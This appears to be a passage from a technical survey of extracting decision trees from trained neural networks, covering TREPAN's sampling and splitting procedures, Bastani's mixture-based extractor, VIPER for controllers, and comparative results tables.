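TREPAN uses statistical tests to decide whether a node needs new estimates. It compares the training rows at the node with those at the nearest ancestor that has its own estimates. It uses a chi-squared test for categorical features and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for numerical features, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If any feature that the path has not yet constrained differs significantly, TREPAN makes new estimates for all the node's features. Otherwise, it uses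 the ancestor's estimates.

Testing many features increases the chance of a false alarm, so TREPAN divides the significance level by the number of features. With ten features and an overall level of 5%, each test uses a level of 0.5%. In the example, 40 homeowners out of 50 differ significantly from 50 out of 100, but 4 out of 5 would not, although the percentage is the same.

### Getting inputs to a deep node

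An input is useful at a node only if it satisfies every test on the path to that node. The obvious way to get such inputs is rejection sampling, which draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the node. If every split is even, one input in 2ᵈ reaches a given node at depth d. Collecting 1,000 inputs then takes about 32,000 draws at depth 5, a million at depth 10 and a billion at depth 20.

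The network has to label only the inputs that the program keeps, so a million draws may be practical. But splits are often uneven, and a node that receives one input in 100,000 needs about 100 million draws to collect 1,000 inputs. If the program makes a fixed number of draws, deep nodes get too few inputs, just as they do with a fixed set of training rows.

TREPAN avoids most of this waste by applying the tests as it draws each input. If a path requires an age above 40, TREPAN draws ages only from the part of the distribution above 40. An m-of-n test is harder because an input can pass it in several ways. Craven's procedure, DrawInstance, picks one of the test's conditions at random, makes it true, and repeats until the test passes. It is more likely to pick conditions that are more likely to hold anyway. To send an input down the "no" branch, it makes n − m + 1 of the conditions false.

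Craven illustrates the procedure with two features. The first, x₁, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the second, x₂, is true half the time. The path requires x₁ to be above 0.4 and at least one of two conditions to hold: x₁ is below 0.6, or x₂ is true. DrawInstance works as follows:

1. It applies the simple test, which leaves x₁ spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.
2. It works out how likely each listed condition now is. The chance that x₁ is below 0.6 is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, and the chance that x₂ is true is 1/2.
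3. It picks a condition in proportion to these chances. That gives (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5 for the first and 3/5 for the second.
4. It makes the chosen condition true and draws whatever is still open. If it chose x₂, for example, it sets x₂ to true and draws x₁ from between 0.4 and 1.

Craven states that this gives the joint distribution of the features under the constraints, but it does not. The procedure makes x₂ true whenever it picks the second condition, and half the time when it picks the first, so the total probability is 3/5 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.8. The correct figure is the probability that x₂ is true divided by the probability that at least one condition holds, which is (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. The full comparison is:

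| Conditions that hold | Correct share | DrawInstance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 40% |
| Only x₁ below 0.6 | 25% | 20% |
| Only x₂ true | 50% | 40% |

The procedure generates too many inputs that meet both conditions because it can produce them by picking either condition. If the network predicted repayment only for those inputs, the learner would estimate the share of repayers at this node as 40% instead of 25%.

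An exact alternative is to draw both features after step 1 and start again whenever neither condition holds, which happens one time in three. This can be slow for other tests. For example, if a test requires at least five of ten independent conditions and each holds 10% of the time, only about one draw in 600 passes.

TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path through the tree. Without this restriction, finding an input that passes every test on a path could become a satisfiability problem, for which no efficient general method is known.

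### A mixture of Gaussians

Bastani and colleagues draw inputs from a distribution that captures some relations between features from the start. They model the data as a mixture of K groups. Within a group, each feature follows its own normal distribution (also called a Gaussian) independently of the others:

p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ)

Here φⱼ is the share of cases in group j, and μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i in that group. The groups are "axis-aligned", meaning that features do not vary together inside a group. They can still vary together in the data as a whole, because a group with high ages may also have high savings. A standard algorithm, expectation–maximisation, finds the groups.

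The extracted trees test one feature at a time against a threshold, so the tests on a path restrict each feature to an interval from sᵢ to tᵢ. Some intervals may have no lower or upper limit. The program can then draw from the part of the mixture that reaches the node without discarding anything. It first gives each group a new weight, proportional to

φⱼ Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

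where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The product is the chance that a member of the group passes all the tests. The program picks a group by these weights and draws each feature from that group's normal curve, cut off at sᵢ and tᵢ.

Suppose half the applicants belong to a younger group, with a mean age of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, and half to an older group, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. At a node for applicants aged 40 or under, a member of the younger group passes with probability Φ(2) = 0.977 and a member of the older group with probability Φ(−1) = 0.159. The younger group's share of the generated applicants therefore rises from 50% to 86%. If its members have smaller savings, the generated applicants will mostly have small savings too, even though the path contains no test on savings. TREPAN would have to estimate this shift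 from the training rows at the node, which may be very few.

Bastani and colleagues compared their extractor with Breiman and Shang's "born-again trees", a 1996 method that relies on rejection sampling. Both methods used the same fitted mixture. The new extractor had higher fidelity at every tree size on the two problems tested, diabetes risk and cart-pole. Its trees were also more consistent with one another. When each method built ten trees for the diabetes problem with a sample-size setting of 20,000, pairs of trees from the new extractor had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes on average, compared with 25% for the born-again trees.

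They also compared their extractor with CART, a standard tree learner that generates no inputs, on 12 further problems. The extractor had higher fidelity on all of them, though sometimes only slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.956 and CART 0.949 for a network that diagnoses breast cancer, and it scored 0.997 and CART 0.964 for one that classifies skin diseases.

### Uniform sampling

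Uniform sampling ignores the data, except perhaps to find the lowest and highest value of each feature. Every combination of values within those ranges is equally likely. Craven considers this reasonable if the goal is a description that is equally faithful everywhere. TREPAN does not sample this way because a tree small enough to read often cannot match the network everywhere, and it is then better for the tree to match it on the cases that are likely to occur.

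Sometimes inputs must be generated because the original training data is unavailable. In *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies*, Unceta, Palacios and colleagues (2019) consider a company that needs to replace a model after losing its training data. They trained small neural networks on six data sets, generated up to a million inputs for each by four methods, and fitted decision trees and other models to the networks' labels. Uniform sampling worked best for decision trees. They suggest that a tree needs examples in every region to create its leaves.

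The result is little evidence of fidelity on real cases. The researchers measured agreement on ten million points that they had also drawn uniformly, so the test favoured the method that covers the whole space evenly. The result does show that uniform sampling suits trees when the goal is to describe the network evenly across that space. Even then, the trees improved only slowly as the number of points grew, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of covering a space with many features.

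### Sampling near the decision boundary

Most inputs give the learner little information about where the network changes its answer. Suppose a network rejects applicants with no income, approves those who earn $100,000, and switches once in between. Ten evenly spaced queries would narrow the switching point to a range of about $9,000, while ten queries that each halve the remaining range would narrow it to about $100.

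With more features, the switching point becomes a boundary that a program has to follow. One method Unceta and colleagues tested draws random inputs until two of them get different labels, then repeatedly halves the line between them until it has a point very close to the boundary. From there it moves in small steps, in directions that take it back and forth across the boundary. Half of its inputs come from uniform sampling, because otherwise it could miss boundaries elsewhere.

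ALPA, the method in *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015), uses the training data to find the boundary. Arzamasov and colleagues describe its generator as follows:

1. Take the training rows about which the original model is least certain. In their version this is 20% of the rows.
2. Pair each one with the nearest row that the model puts in a different class.
3. Sort the pairs by distance, closest first.
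4. Create a new input on the line between the two rows of each pair.
5. Repeat the previous step until there are enough inputs. The program tries different amounts, up to 2.5 new inputs per training row, and keeps the one that works best.

The new inputs are likely to fall near the boundary because it must cross the line between the two rows. They also stay close to real data, unlike points from a search of the whole space. The original article tested ALPA on neural networks, support vector machines and random forests over 25 data sets. The trees and rules it produced had significantly higher accuracy and fidelity than those from conventional learners.

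Arzamasov and colleagues, however, found that when they limited or tuned the size of the trees, adding ALPA's inputs tended to make them less accurate than trees learned from the original 400 rows alone. They point out that the earlier study had not restricted tree size in this way. Extra detail about the boundary helps a tree that can make many splits, but a tree with eight leaves cannot follow the boundary closely. Concentrating the inputs near the boundary also gives difficult cases more weight than they have in the data, which can lead a small tree to use its few splits on those cases instead of on the distinctions that affect the most cases.

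*TabKD* (2026) argues, however, that a generator that aims only for realism may produce rows that neither cover the decision boundary nor reveal where the simpler model is weak. A compromise is to start with ordinary inputs and use the results to choose the next batch. *Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah and Morik, 2020) builds a training set this way, using the original model's predictions, and reports better results than traditional surrogate methods on several real data sets.

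### Comparing the generators

Arzamasov and colleagues made an unusually broad comparison of generators. Their framework, PRELIM, changes only the generator. They ran it on 30 two-class data sets with only numerical features. From each they took 100 or 400 training rows, repeated this 25 times with different rows, and tested the results on the remaining data. The original models were random forests and boosted trees (sequences of trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it). For decision trees, the generators brought the total to 100,000 examples.

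Four generators (noise on whole rows, random points in a ball, MUNGE and SMOTE) consistently improved the trees' accuracy and fidelity without making them noticeably larger. With noise on whole rows, the trees closed 20% to 60% of the accuracy gap between an ordinary tree and the original model. With 400 rows and trees of limited or tuned size, uniform sampling and sampling each feature from its own distribution tended to make the trees less accurate than using no generated inputs.

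Even a good generator did not always help. With 400 rows and a random forest as the original model, noise on whole rows improved a tuned decision tree in 479 of 750 runs, made no difference in 64 and made it worse in 207.

The pattern is clearest in the results for subgroup discovery, the task of finding a single rule that picks out a group with unusually many positive cases. The score is the group's share of all cases multiplied by how far its rate of positives exceeds the overall rate. A rule that covers 20% of cases, of which 80% are positive against 40% overall, scores 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. With boosted trees as the original model, one subgroup learner had these average scores:

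| Added inputs | 100 training rows | 400 training rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| Unlabelled real cases | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Relabelled training rows | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Random points in a ball around real rows | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Noise on whole rows | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| MUNGE | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| SMOTE | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| ALPA's generator | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Separate kernel estimate for each feature | 7.3% | 8.4% |
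| Mixture of axis-aligned Gaussians | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| Uniform | 6.9% | 7.5% |

Unlabelled real cases did best, although they never outnumbered the inputs from most generators. Altered copies came next, and generators that lose most of the relations between features did worst.

These scores should not count too heavily against TREPAN or Bastani's extractor. PRELIM borrowed their distributions but drew all the inputs at once from the whole of each. It did not re-estimate the distributions at each node, as TREPAN does, or generate more inputs for nodes that had too few, as both do. The study also included no neural networks. Its main aim was accuracy, so the learners received the original rows with their true labels as well as the generated rows, though for decision trees the results were almost the same with the generated rows alone.

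### Newer generators

Programs that learn to produce realistic tables have improved a great deal since TREPAN. Fakoor and colleagues tried one on 30 data sets, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce rows that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The original models were large ensembles, and the simpler ones were networks, random forests and boosted trees. On problems with two classes, the best of the simpler models had these average accuracies:

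| Training inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original data with true labels | 82.85% |
| GAN | 83.17% |
| MUNGE | 83.72% |
| Relabelled training rows | 83.89% |
| Gibbs sampling, 1 round | 84.21% |
| Gibbs sampling, 5 rounds | 84.04% |
| Gibbs sampling, 10 rounds | 83.74% |
| Original ensemble | 84.40% |

Relabelling the training rows was more useful than generating inputs with the GAN, except on problems with more than two classes, where the GAN did better. Gibbs sampling worked best when its samples stayed close to the training rows.

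Fakoor and colleagues also derive a bound that separates the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of their quality. With high probability,

D(real) ≤ D(generated) + √((V − log δ)/m) + ‖p − q‖₁

D is the average disagreement between the two models, m is the number of generated inputs, V measures how flexible the simpler model is, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The last term is the distance between the real distribution p and the generated distribution q. More inputs shrink the middle term but leave the last one unchanged. For instance, if a generator puts 10% of its probability in the wrong places, the distance stays at 0.2. The bound describes the worst case, since a mismatch does no harm where the two models agree.

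In *GEAR*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive a bound with the same two parts and test four generators: the GAN that Fakoor and colleagues had tried, a statistical method that preserves dependence between features, and two newer programs, one based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Their original models are tabular foundation models, large networks that predict from a labelled table without further training. They generate between 1 and 40 inputs for each real row and discard any labels the generators produce. They first train the simpler models to imitate the large network on these inputs, then continue training them on the real rows, using both the true labels and the large network's predictions.

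On two-class problems, this raised the simpler networks' AUC by 1.8 to 2.2 points compared with imitation on real rows alone. AUC is the chance, here in percent, that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The gains shrank as more inputs were added, at a rate that depended on the generator.

The simpler models in both studies were networks or collections of trees, and the main results measure how well these models predicted the true answers. A single tree with ten nodes can make far less use of a large number of realistic inputs, so the gains may not carry over to extracted trees.

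## Growing a decision tree by querying the network

The 1994 method that preceded TREPAN learned if-then rules, and Craven notes that as a set of rules grows, it becomes harder to find inputs that no rule covers yet. A tree learner avoids this problem because even a decision tree with a single leaf assigns a class to every possible input. It can start with one leaf, look for inputs on which the tree and the network disagree, and stop at any size with a tree that covers every input.

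### TREPAN step by step

TREPAN builds its tree as follows:

1. Run every training row through the network and replace its true label with the network's answer.
2. Start with one leaf that covers all inputs. Top up its examples to the minimum number with query instances, give it the most common class and put it in a queue.
3. Take the most promising leaf from the queue and find the single yes-or-no test with the highest gain on its examples.
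4. Try to improve this test by extending it to an m-of-n test.
5. Turn the leaf into an internal node with the resulting test and add a new leaf for each outcome. Each new leaf keeps the training rows that reach it, receives fresh query instances up to the minimum, and takes the most common class among them.
6. Put each new leaf in the queue, unless the network almost certainly gives the same answer for every input that reaches it.
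7. Go back to step 3 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

The minimum applies to leaves as well as internal nodes, because a leaf needs enough examples to be assigned the right class. With a minimum of 10,000 examples per node, a tree with 10 internal nodes and 11 leaves takes at most 210,000 query instances.

In step 3, a test on a category compares one value with all the others ("is the job type self-employed?"). A test on a measurement compares it with a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training rows. TREPAN only considers thresholds between examples of different classes, because Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the threshold with the highest gain always lies at such a point. If the network predicts repayment at ages 30 and 34 and default at 41, the only candidate is 37.5.

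### From one condition to m of n

The search in step 4 starts with the best single test and repeatedly adds a condition, using one of two operators. The first keeps m the same, which makes the test easier to pass, as when 2-of-{a, b} becomes 2-of-{a, b, c}. The second also raises m by one, which makes the test harder to pass, as when 2-of-{a, b} becomes 3-of-{a, b, c}.

The loan network shows why this is worth doing. It predicts repayment for applicants who have a steady income and meet at least two of three other conditions. Suppose the tree has already split on steady income and all combinations of facts are equally likely. The network predicts repayment for half of the applicants on the "yes" branch, and the search can proceed like this:

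| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| Owns a home | 0.189 |
| 2-of-{owns a home, repaid an earlier loan} | 0.311 |
| 2-of-{owns a home, repaid an earlier loan, no debts} | 1 |

The last test separates the classes perfectly, so two internal nodes describe the whole network. A tree with only single-feature tests needed six.

Extending a test can also lower its gain before a further extension raises it. At the top of the loan tree, steady income has a gain of 0.311, but the best tests that add one condition, such as 2-of-{steady income, owns a home}, have a gain of only 0.298. A search that keeps only its best test would stop at steady income. The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis keeps the two best, so it can continue from the weaker test and reach 3-of-{steady income, owns a home, repaid an earlier loan, no debts}, which has a gain of 0.586. This test misclassifies only applicants who meet every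 condition except steady income, and a second test on income corrects that.

Craven justifies keeping two tests with a different example, in which the target is "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are false" and the search happens to start from "x₁ is true". Craven argues that a search that kept only one test would miss the target. But that search could still find "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true", which divides the inputs in the same way with the branches swapped.

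When a program compares many possible extensions to a test, some will look slightly better by chance. TREPAN therefore accepts an extension only if a chi-squared test shows that the extended test divides the examples significantly differently from the unextended one. When the search ends, TREPAN drops any condition it can remove without lowering the gain.

### Which leaf to split next

In an ordinary tree learner, the order in which leaves are split makes little difference, because the decision to stop depends on each leaf alone. TREPAN has a limit on the size of the whole tree, so the order determines which parts of the network's function the tree describes in detail. It gives each leaf N the score

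f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf's class matches the network's. A leaf with a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. One with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first even though it receives only a quarter as many inputs.

The score is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. Splitting the second leaf could therefore raise the tree's overall fidelity by at most 5 percentage points. However, the score measures only the room for improvement. If no available test separates the classes at that leaf, TREPAN will still expand it first and gain little.

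### When to stop splitting

TREPAN stops splitting a leaf if it is confident that at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs there belong to one class. Suppose the network has labelled m inputs at the leaf and a share p̂ of them has the most common class. A standard confidence interval puts the true share at no less than

[p̂ + z²/2m − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

where z depends on the significance level. It is 1.645 for a 5% level and 2.326 for a 1% level. If all the answers agree, p̂ is 1 and the square root reduces to z/2m. The two terms in z²/2m then cancel, which leaves

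1 / (1 + z²/m) = m / (m + z²)

Setting this equal to 1 − ε and solving for m gives the number of unanimous answers that TREPAN needs:

m = z²(1 − ε)/ε

For ε = 0.05, this is about 52 answers at the 5% level and 103 at the 1% level. Because the interval is an approximation, the rule is slightly too lenient at the 5% level and too strict at the 1% level. If exactly 95% of the inputs at a leaf had the same class, all 52 answers would agree 6.9% of the time, and all 103 would agree 0.5% of the time.

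In the published experiments, each leaf already had at least 1,000 labelled examples, so a leaf whose examples all had the same label always passed. But a single different label sent the leaf back to the queue. Unless the network's function is very simple, the tree therefore usually stops growing when it reaches the size limit.

TREPAN can also choose a smaller tree than the limit allows. Each expansion produces a complete tree, so the program can measure every tree's fidelity on held-out examples and return the most faithful one. It then merges any branches that lead only to leaves of the same class, which makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

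C4.5 and CART instead grow a tree that is too large and then prune it, because a split that achieves little by itself may make a later split useful. Craven stops early because a readable tree needs a size limit anyway. He also reports that stopping early did not seem to miss useful later splits in practice, perhaps because m-of-n tests combine several conditions at once.

### Results on four data sets

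Craven and Shavlik first tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They required at least 1,000 examples for each split and limited the trees to 15 internal nodes. For comparison, they trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a tree learner with m-of-n tests, directly on the data. All the scores come from examples that the learners had not seen:

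| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy, C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy, ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy, TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity, TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Internal nodes, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
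| Internal nodes, ID2-of-3 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| Internal nodes, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditions, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Conditions, ID2-of-3 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |
| Conditions, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than both kinds of conventional tree on every task, and the differences were statistically significant on all but the promoters task. On heart disease, TREPAN closed 10.8 points of the 13.5-point accuracy gap between C4.5 and the network. On protein coding, where C4.5 already had 20,000 examples, TREPAN closed only 1.1 points of a 3.8-point gap, but its tree had 10 nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5.

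On promoters, the tree gave the correct answer for 87.6% of the examples but matched the network's answer for only 85.7%, so its accuracy overstates how well it describes the network. Because there are only two classes, one of them must have been right in each of the 14.3% of examples where they disagreed. The accuracy figures imply that it was the tree in about 40% of these cases.

TREPAN's trees had the fewest internal nodes, partly because they were limited to 15, while the other two learners had no such limit. But TREPAN's trees contained more conditions than C4.5's on three of the four tasks, because one m-of-n test can list many conditions.

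### Larger experiments

Craven's thesis repeats the comparison with more demanding settings and two more tasks: predicting the stress of letters in English words and diagnosing faults on telephone lines. TREPAN considered at least 10,000 examples at each node and could use up to 31 internal nodes. It required 1% significance for the purity rule and used held-back data to help choose among the successive trees. ID2-of-3+ improves on ID2-of-3 and shares several features with TREPAN, including the search that keeps two tests.

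| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| Word stress | 87.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
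| Voting | 92.2% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

TREPAN was significantly more accurate than both conventional learners on protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults. On word stress it was significantly less accurate than ID2-of-3+. Craven attributes this largely to the limit on tree size. Craven deliberately chose tasks on which networks did better than conventional trees, so the results don't show how often extraction beats ordinary tree learning in general.

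For the telephone task, the oracle was a group of 20 networks that voted on each answer, with 942 units in total on average. TREPAN treated the whole group as one model and needed no changes. Its trees had only 9.5 internal nodes on average:

| Task | Nodes, C4.5 | Nodes, ID2-of-3+ | Nodes, TREPAN | Conditions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 153.3 | 63.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 13.0 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
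| Word stress | 87.8 | 137.0 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 7.0 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 215.0 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

The promoter trees contained 105.5 conditions (about nine per node), compared with 23.8 conditions in the first experiment. Their fidelity rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Several settings had changed at once, so the cause is uncertain. The wider search probably contributed, because Craven found that it also gave ID2-of-3+ longer tests. The larger samples may have too, since with 10,000 examples, extensions that make very little difference pass the chi-squared test.

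### A tree that converges

Bastani and colleagues returned to single-feature tests in 2017, which allowed them to prove something about the result. They began by defining the tree that a greedy learner would build if it could query the network without limit. This exact greedy tree starts as one leaf. For a group of inputs C, it uses the impurity

H(C) = (1 − Σᵧ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C]

where f(x) is the network's answer and Pr[C] is the probability that an input belongs to the group. The first factor, called the Gini impurity, is the chance that two random inputs from the group get different answers. The gain of splitting the group at threshold t of feature i is

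G(i, t) = H(C) − H(C and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(C and xᵢ > t)

At each step, the algorithm finds the best split for every leaf and makes the one with the highest gain. It stops when the tree reaches the chosen size or when no split has any gain.

In the loan example, all 32 applicants have an impurity of 0.375. Splitting on steady income leaves 0.25 on the "yes" branch and 0 on the "no" branch, a gain of 0.125. The next split, on home ownership, gains 0.0625. Because the impurity includes Pr[C], the algorithm favours leaves that receive many inputs, as TREPAN does. But it ranks them by the gain from their best split rather than by their current error, so it doesn't waste a node on a leaf that no test can improve.

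To estimate these gains, the practical algorithm draws n inputs separately for each node from the mixture of Gaussians described earlier. The researchers used 1,000 inputs per node to describe a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and 200 for the cart-pole controller, which has only four features.

They prove that for any ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size n large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree agrees with the exact greedy tree on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs. The main difficulty in the proof is that thresholds are continuous, so an estimated threshold is always slightly wrong and sends a few inputs down the wrong branch. They show that the probability of such inputs shrinks to zero at every node as n grows. Once nearly all inputs reach the right leaf, the leaves also get the right labels.

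The theorem guarantees agreement with the exact greedy tree, which may itself differ from the network. In the loan example, a greedy tree with two internal nodes matches the network on 87.5% of applicants, and more queries will not improve that. The theorem also gives no formula for n, and its guarantee applies to inputs from the fitted mixture, which may differ from real inputs.

It also assumes that the best split is never tied, which is false for the loan network. Home ownership, an earlier loan and debt all have the same gain after the split on income, so one sample may produce a tree that tests home ownership and another a tree that tests the earlier loan. These two trees classify 25% of applicants differently, however many inputs the learner draws. The researchers consider exact ties very unlikely in practice, which is reasonable for measurements but less so for a few yes-or-no features.

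The greedy tree can also describe the network poorly even when a better tree of the same size exists. Suppose a network approves applicants who have exactly one of two facts in their favour. Each fact alone leaves approvals and rejections evenly mixed, so no first split has any information gain, and the exact greedy tree remains a single leaf with a fidelity of 50%. A tree with three internal nodes would describe the network perfectly. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) recommends a non-greedy method for such problems. TREPAN's longer tests can also help, because the test "at least one of the two facts" has an information gain of 0.311.

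### Fidelity against CART

The 12 problems on which Bastani and colleagues compared their extractor with CART gave these median scores over 20 random divisions of the data:

| Problem | Original model | Measure | Extractor | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Forest | F₁ | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Network | F₁ | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | Forest | F₁ | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Skin disease | Network | F₁ | 0.997 | 0.964 |
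| Prostate cancer | Forest | F₁ | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Network | F₁ | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel use | Forest | Squared error | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Car fuel use | Network | Squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Forest | Squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | Network | Squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Mountain car | Controller | Agreement | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Pendulum | Controller | Squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |

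F₁ combines the share of the tree's positive answers that match the original model with the share of the model's positive answers that the tree also labels positive. Higher F₁ and agreement are better, as is lower squared error. Several of the margins are small, and so are the data sets. The prostate data covers only 97 patients.

On the student grades, how closely the tree matched the model depended heavily on which model it described. The tree for the forest had a mean squared error of 0.40, while the tree for the network had an error of 4.27. The network's own error in predicting the true grades was 6.60, so the tree was not much closer to the network than the network was to the true grades, and beating CART does not make such a tree a good description of the network.

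### Looking for the smallest tree

Finding the smallest tree that matches a network is hard even with unlimited queries. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that the problem is NP-hard even when the learner can choose its own queries and a small tree computes the function exactly. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends this result to finding a tree within a constant factor of the smallest size. Both results concern the worst case over all functions and input distributions. Koch and colleagues note that an almost efficient algorithm exists when all inputs are equally likely.

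Exact methods can still work on small problems. Vidal and Ferry observe that a program that searches for the best tree of a given size on labelled data could use the network's answers as labels. It would avoid the mistakes of greedy splitting, but its tree would be the best only for the sampled inputs. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) searches for trees that balance agreement with the original model against a readability score that rewards small trees and features the user prefers.

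Another way to use computation is to choose each query more carefully. TREPAN and Bastani's extractor draw random inputs within a node. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) instead represents all the trees that fit the answers so far as solutions to a logical formula, and estimates how many would remain after each possible query. This can reduce the number of queries, which is useful when each one is resource-intensive. However, the method assumes that the function is a decision tree over yes-or-no features, which is seldom guaranteed for a trained network.

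### Trees for controllers

A controller's decisions determine which inputs it receives next. If an extracted tree makes a small mistake while balancing a pole, it may reach a position the network would never have reached, for which the tree has no training examples. An earlier algorithm called DAgger deals with this by running the tree, querying the network for the action it would take in each state the tree reached, and retraining the tree on all the examples collected so far.

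Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to this procedure. Their algorithm, VIPER, first collects states by running the network and then repeats the DAgger loop with a new CART tree each time. Before training each tree, it resamples the collected states in proportion to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward that the network expects from state s if it follows its own choices, and Q(s, a) is the reward it expects if it takes action a first. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake. If the best and worst actions are worth 10 and 9.9 in one state and 10 and 0 in another, the second state appears 100 times as often in the training data. At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in cross-validation.

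This addresses the problem Craven had with the elevator controller, where most disagreements concerned decisions that hardly mattered. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama construct an example in which a learner that counts disagreements would choose the worse of two policies. That policy copies the network on almost every step but makes a single fatal mistake and earns nothing, while the other disagrees with the network much more often and earns almost the maximum reward.

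VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. With the positions of the ball and paddles as features, a VIPER tree of fewer than 1,000 nodes played a version of the video game Pong perfectly. That is far too many nodes for a person to read, but the researchers mainly wanted trees that a program could check. In a simpler version of the game, their checker found a starting position from which the tree would lose, and a slightly longer paddle fixed the problem.

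*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance, but VIPER remains a common baseline. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses it as a baseline for controllers that provide no Q estimates, so it weights each state by the gap between the network's two highest action scores instead.

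Other recent work aims to make the trees easier to use. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes trees after extracting them from neural controllers. In *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026), a neural network selects which measurements to request from study participants. The method then replaces the network with one shallow tree for each measurement period. Researchers can follow these trees by hand and include them in the study's protocol.

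### Other kinds of trees and oracles

TREPAN could not handle numerical outputs, and Karim and Zhou (2015) set out to add this ability in *X-TREPAN*. Their evidence is weak. On a body-fat task, they report 96.8% accuracy for the new version and 92.1% for the old one, but the difference is only three correct answers out of 63 (61 against 58). The task also sorted people into four classes, from "toned" to "obese", so it did not test whether the tree could reproduce a numerical output.

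*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) replaces the tree's yes-or-no tests with tests that assign a probability to each branch. This makes the tree easier to train on the network's outputs, but a reader can no longer trace a decision through a few definite answers.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* develops trees that handle some inputs themselves and pass the difficult ones to the original black-box model. This avoids adding many nodes for a few inputs, but the tree then explains only the decisions it makes itself.

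*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) combines this idea with learning during use. The oracle is a large language model that supervises a system and chooses how to recover from faults. Each of its answers becomes a short rule in the tree, and the tree adds a test only when a later answer contradicts that rule. The tree acts on a rule once the oracle has confirmed it more than once, and refers all other cases to the oracle. Unlike TREPAN, the method does not search for mistakes before they occur, so a rule may be wrong about situations that have not yet come up.

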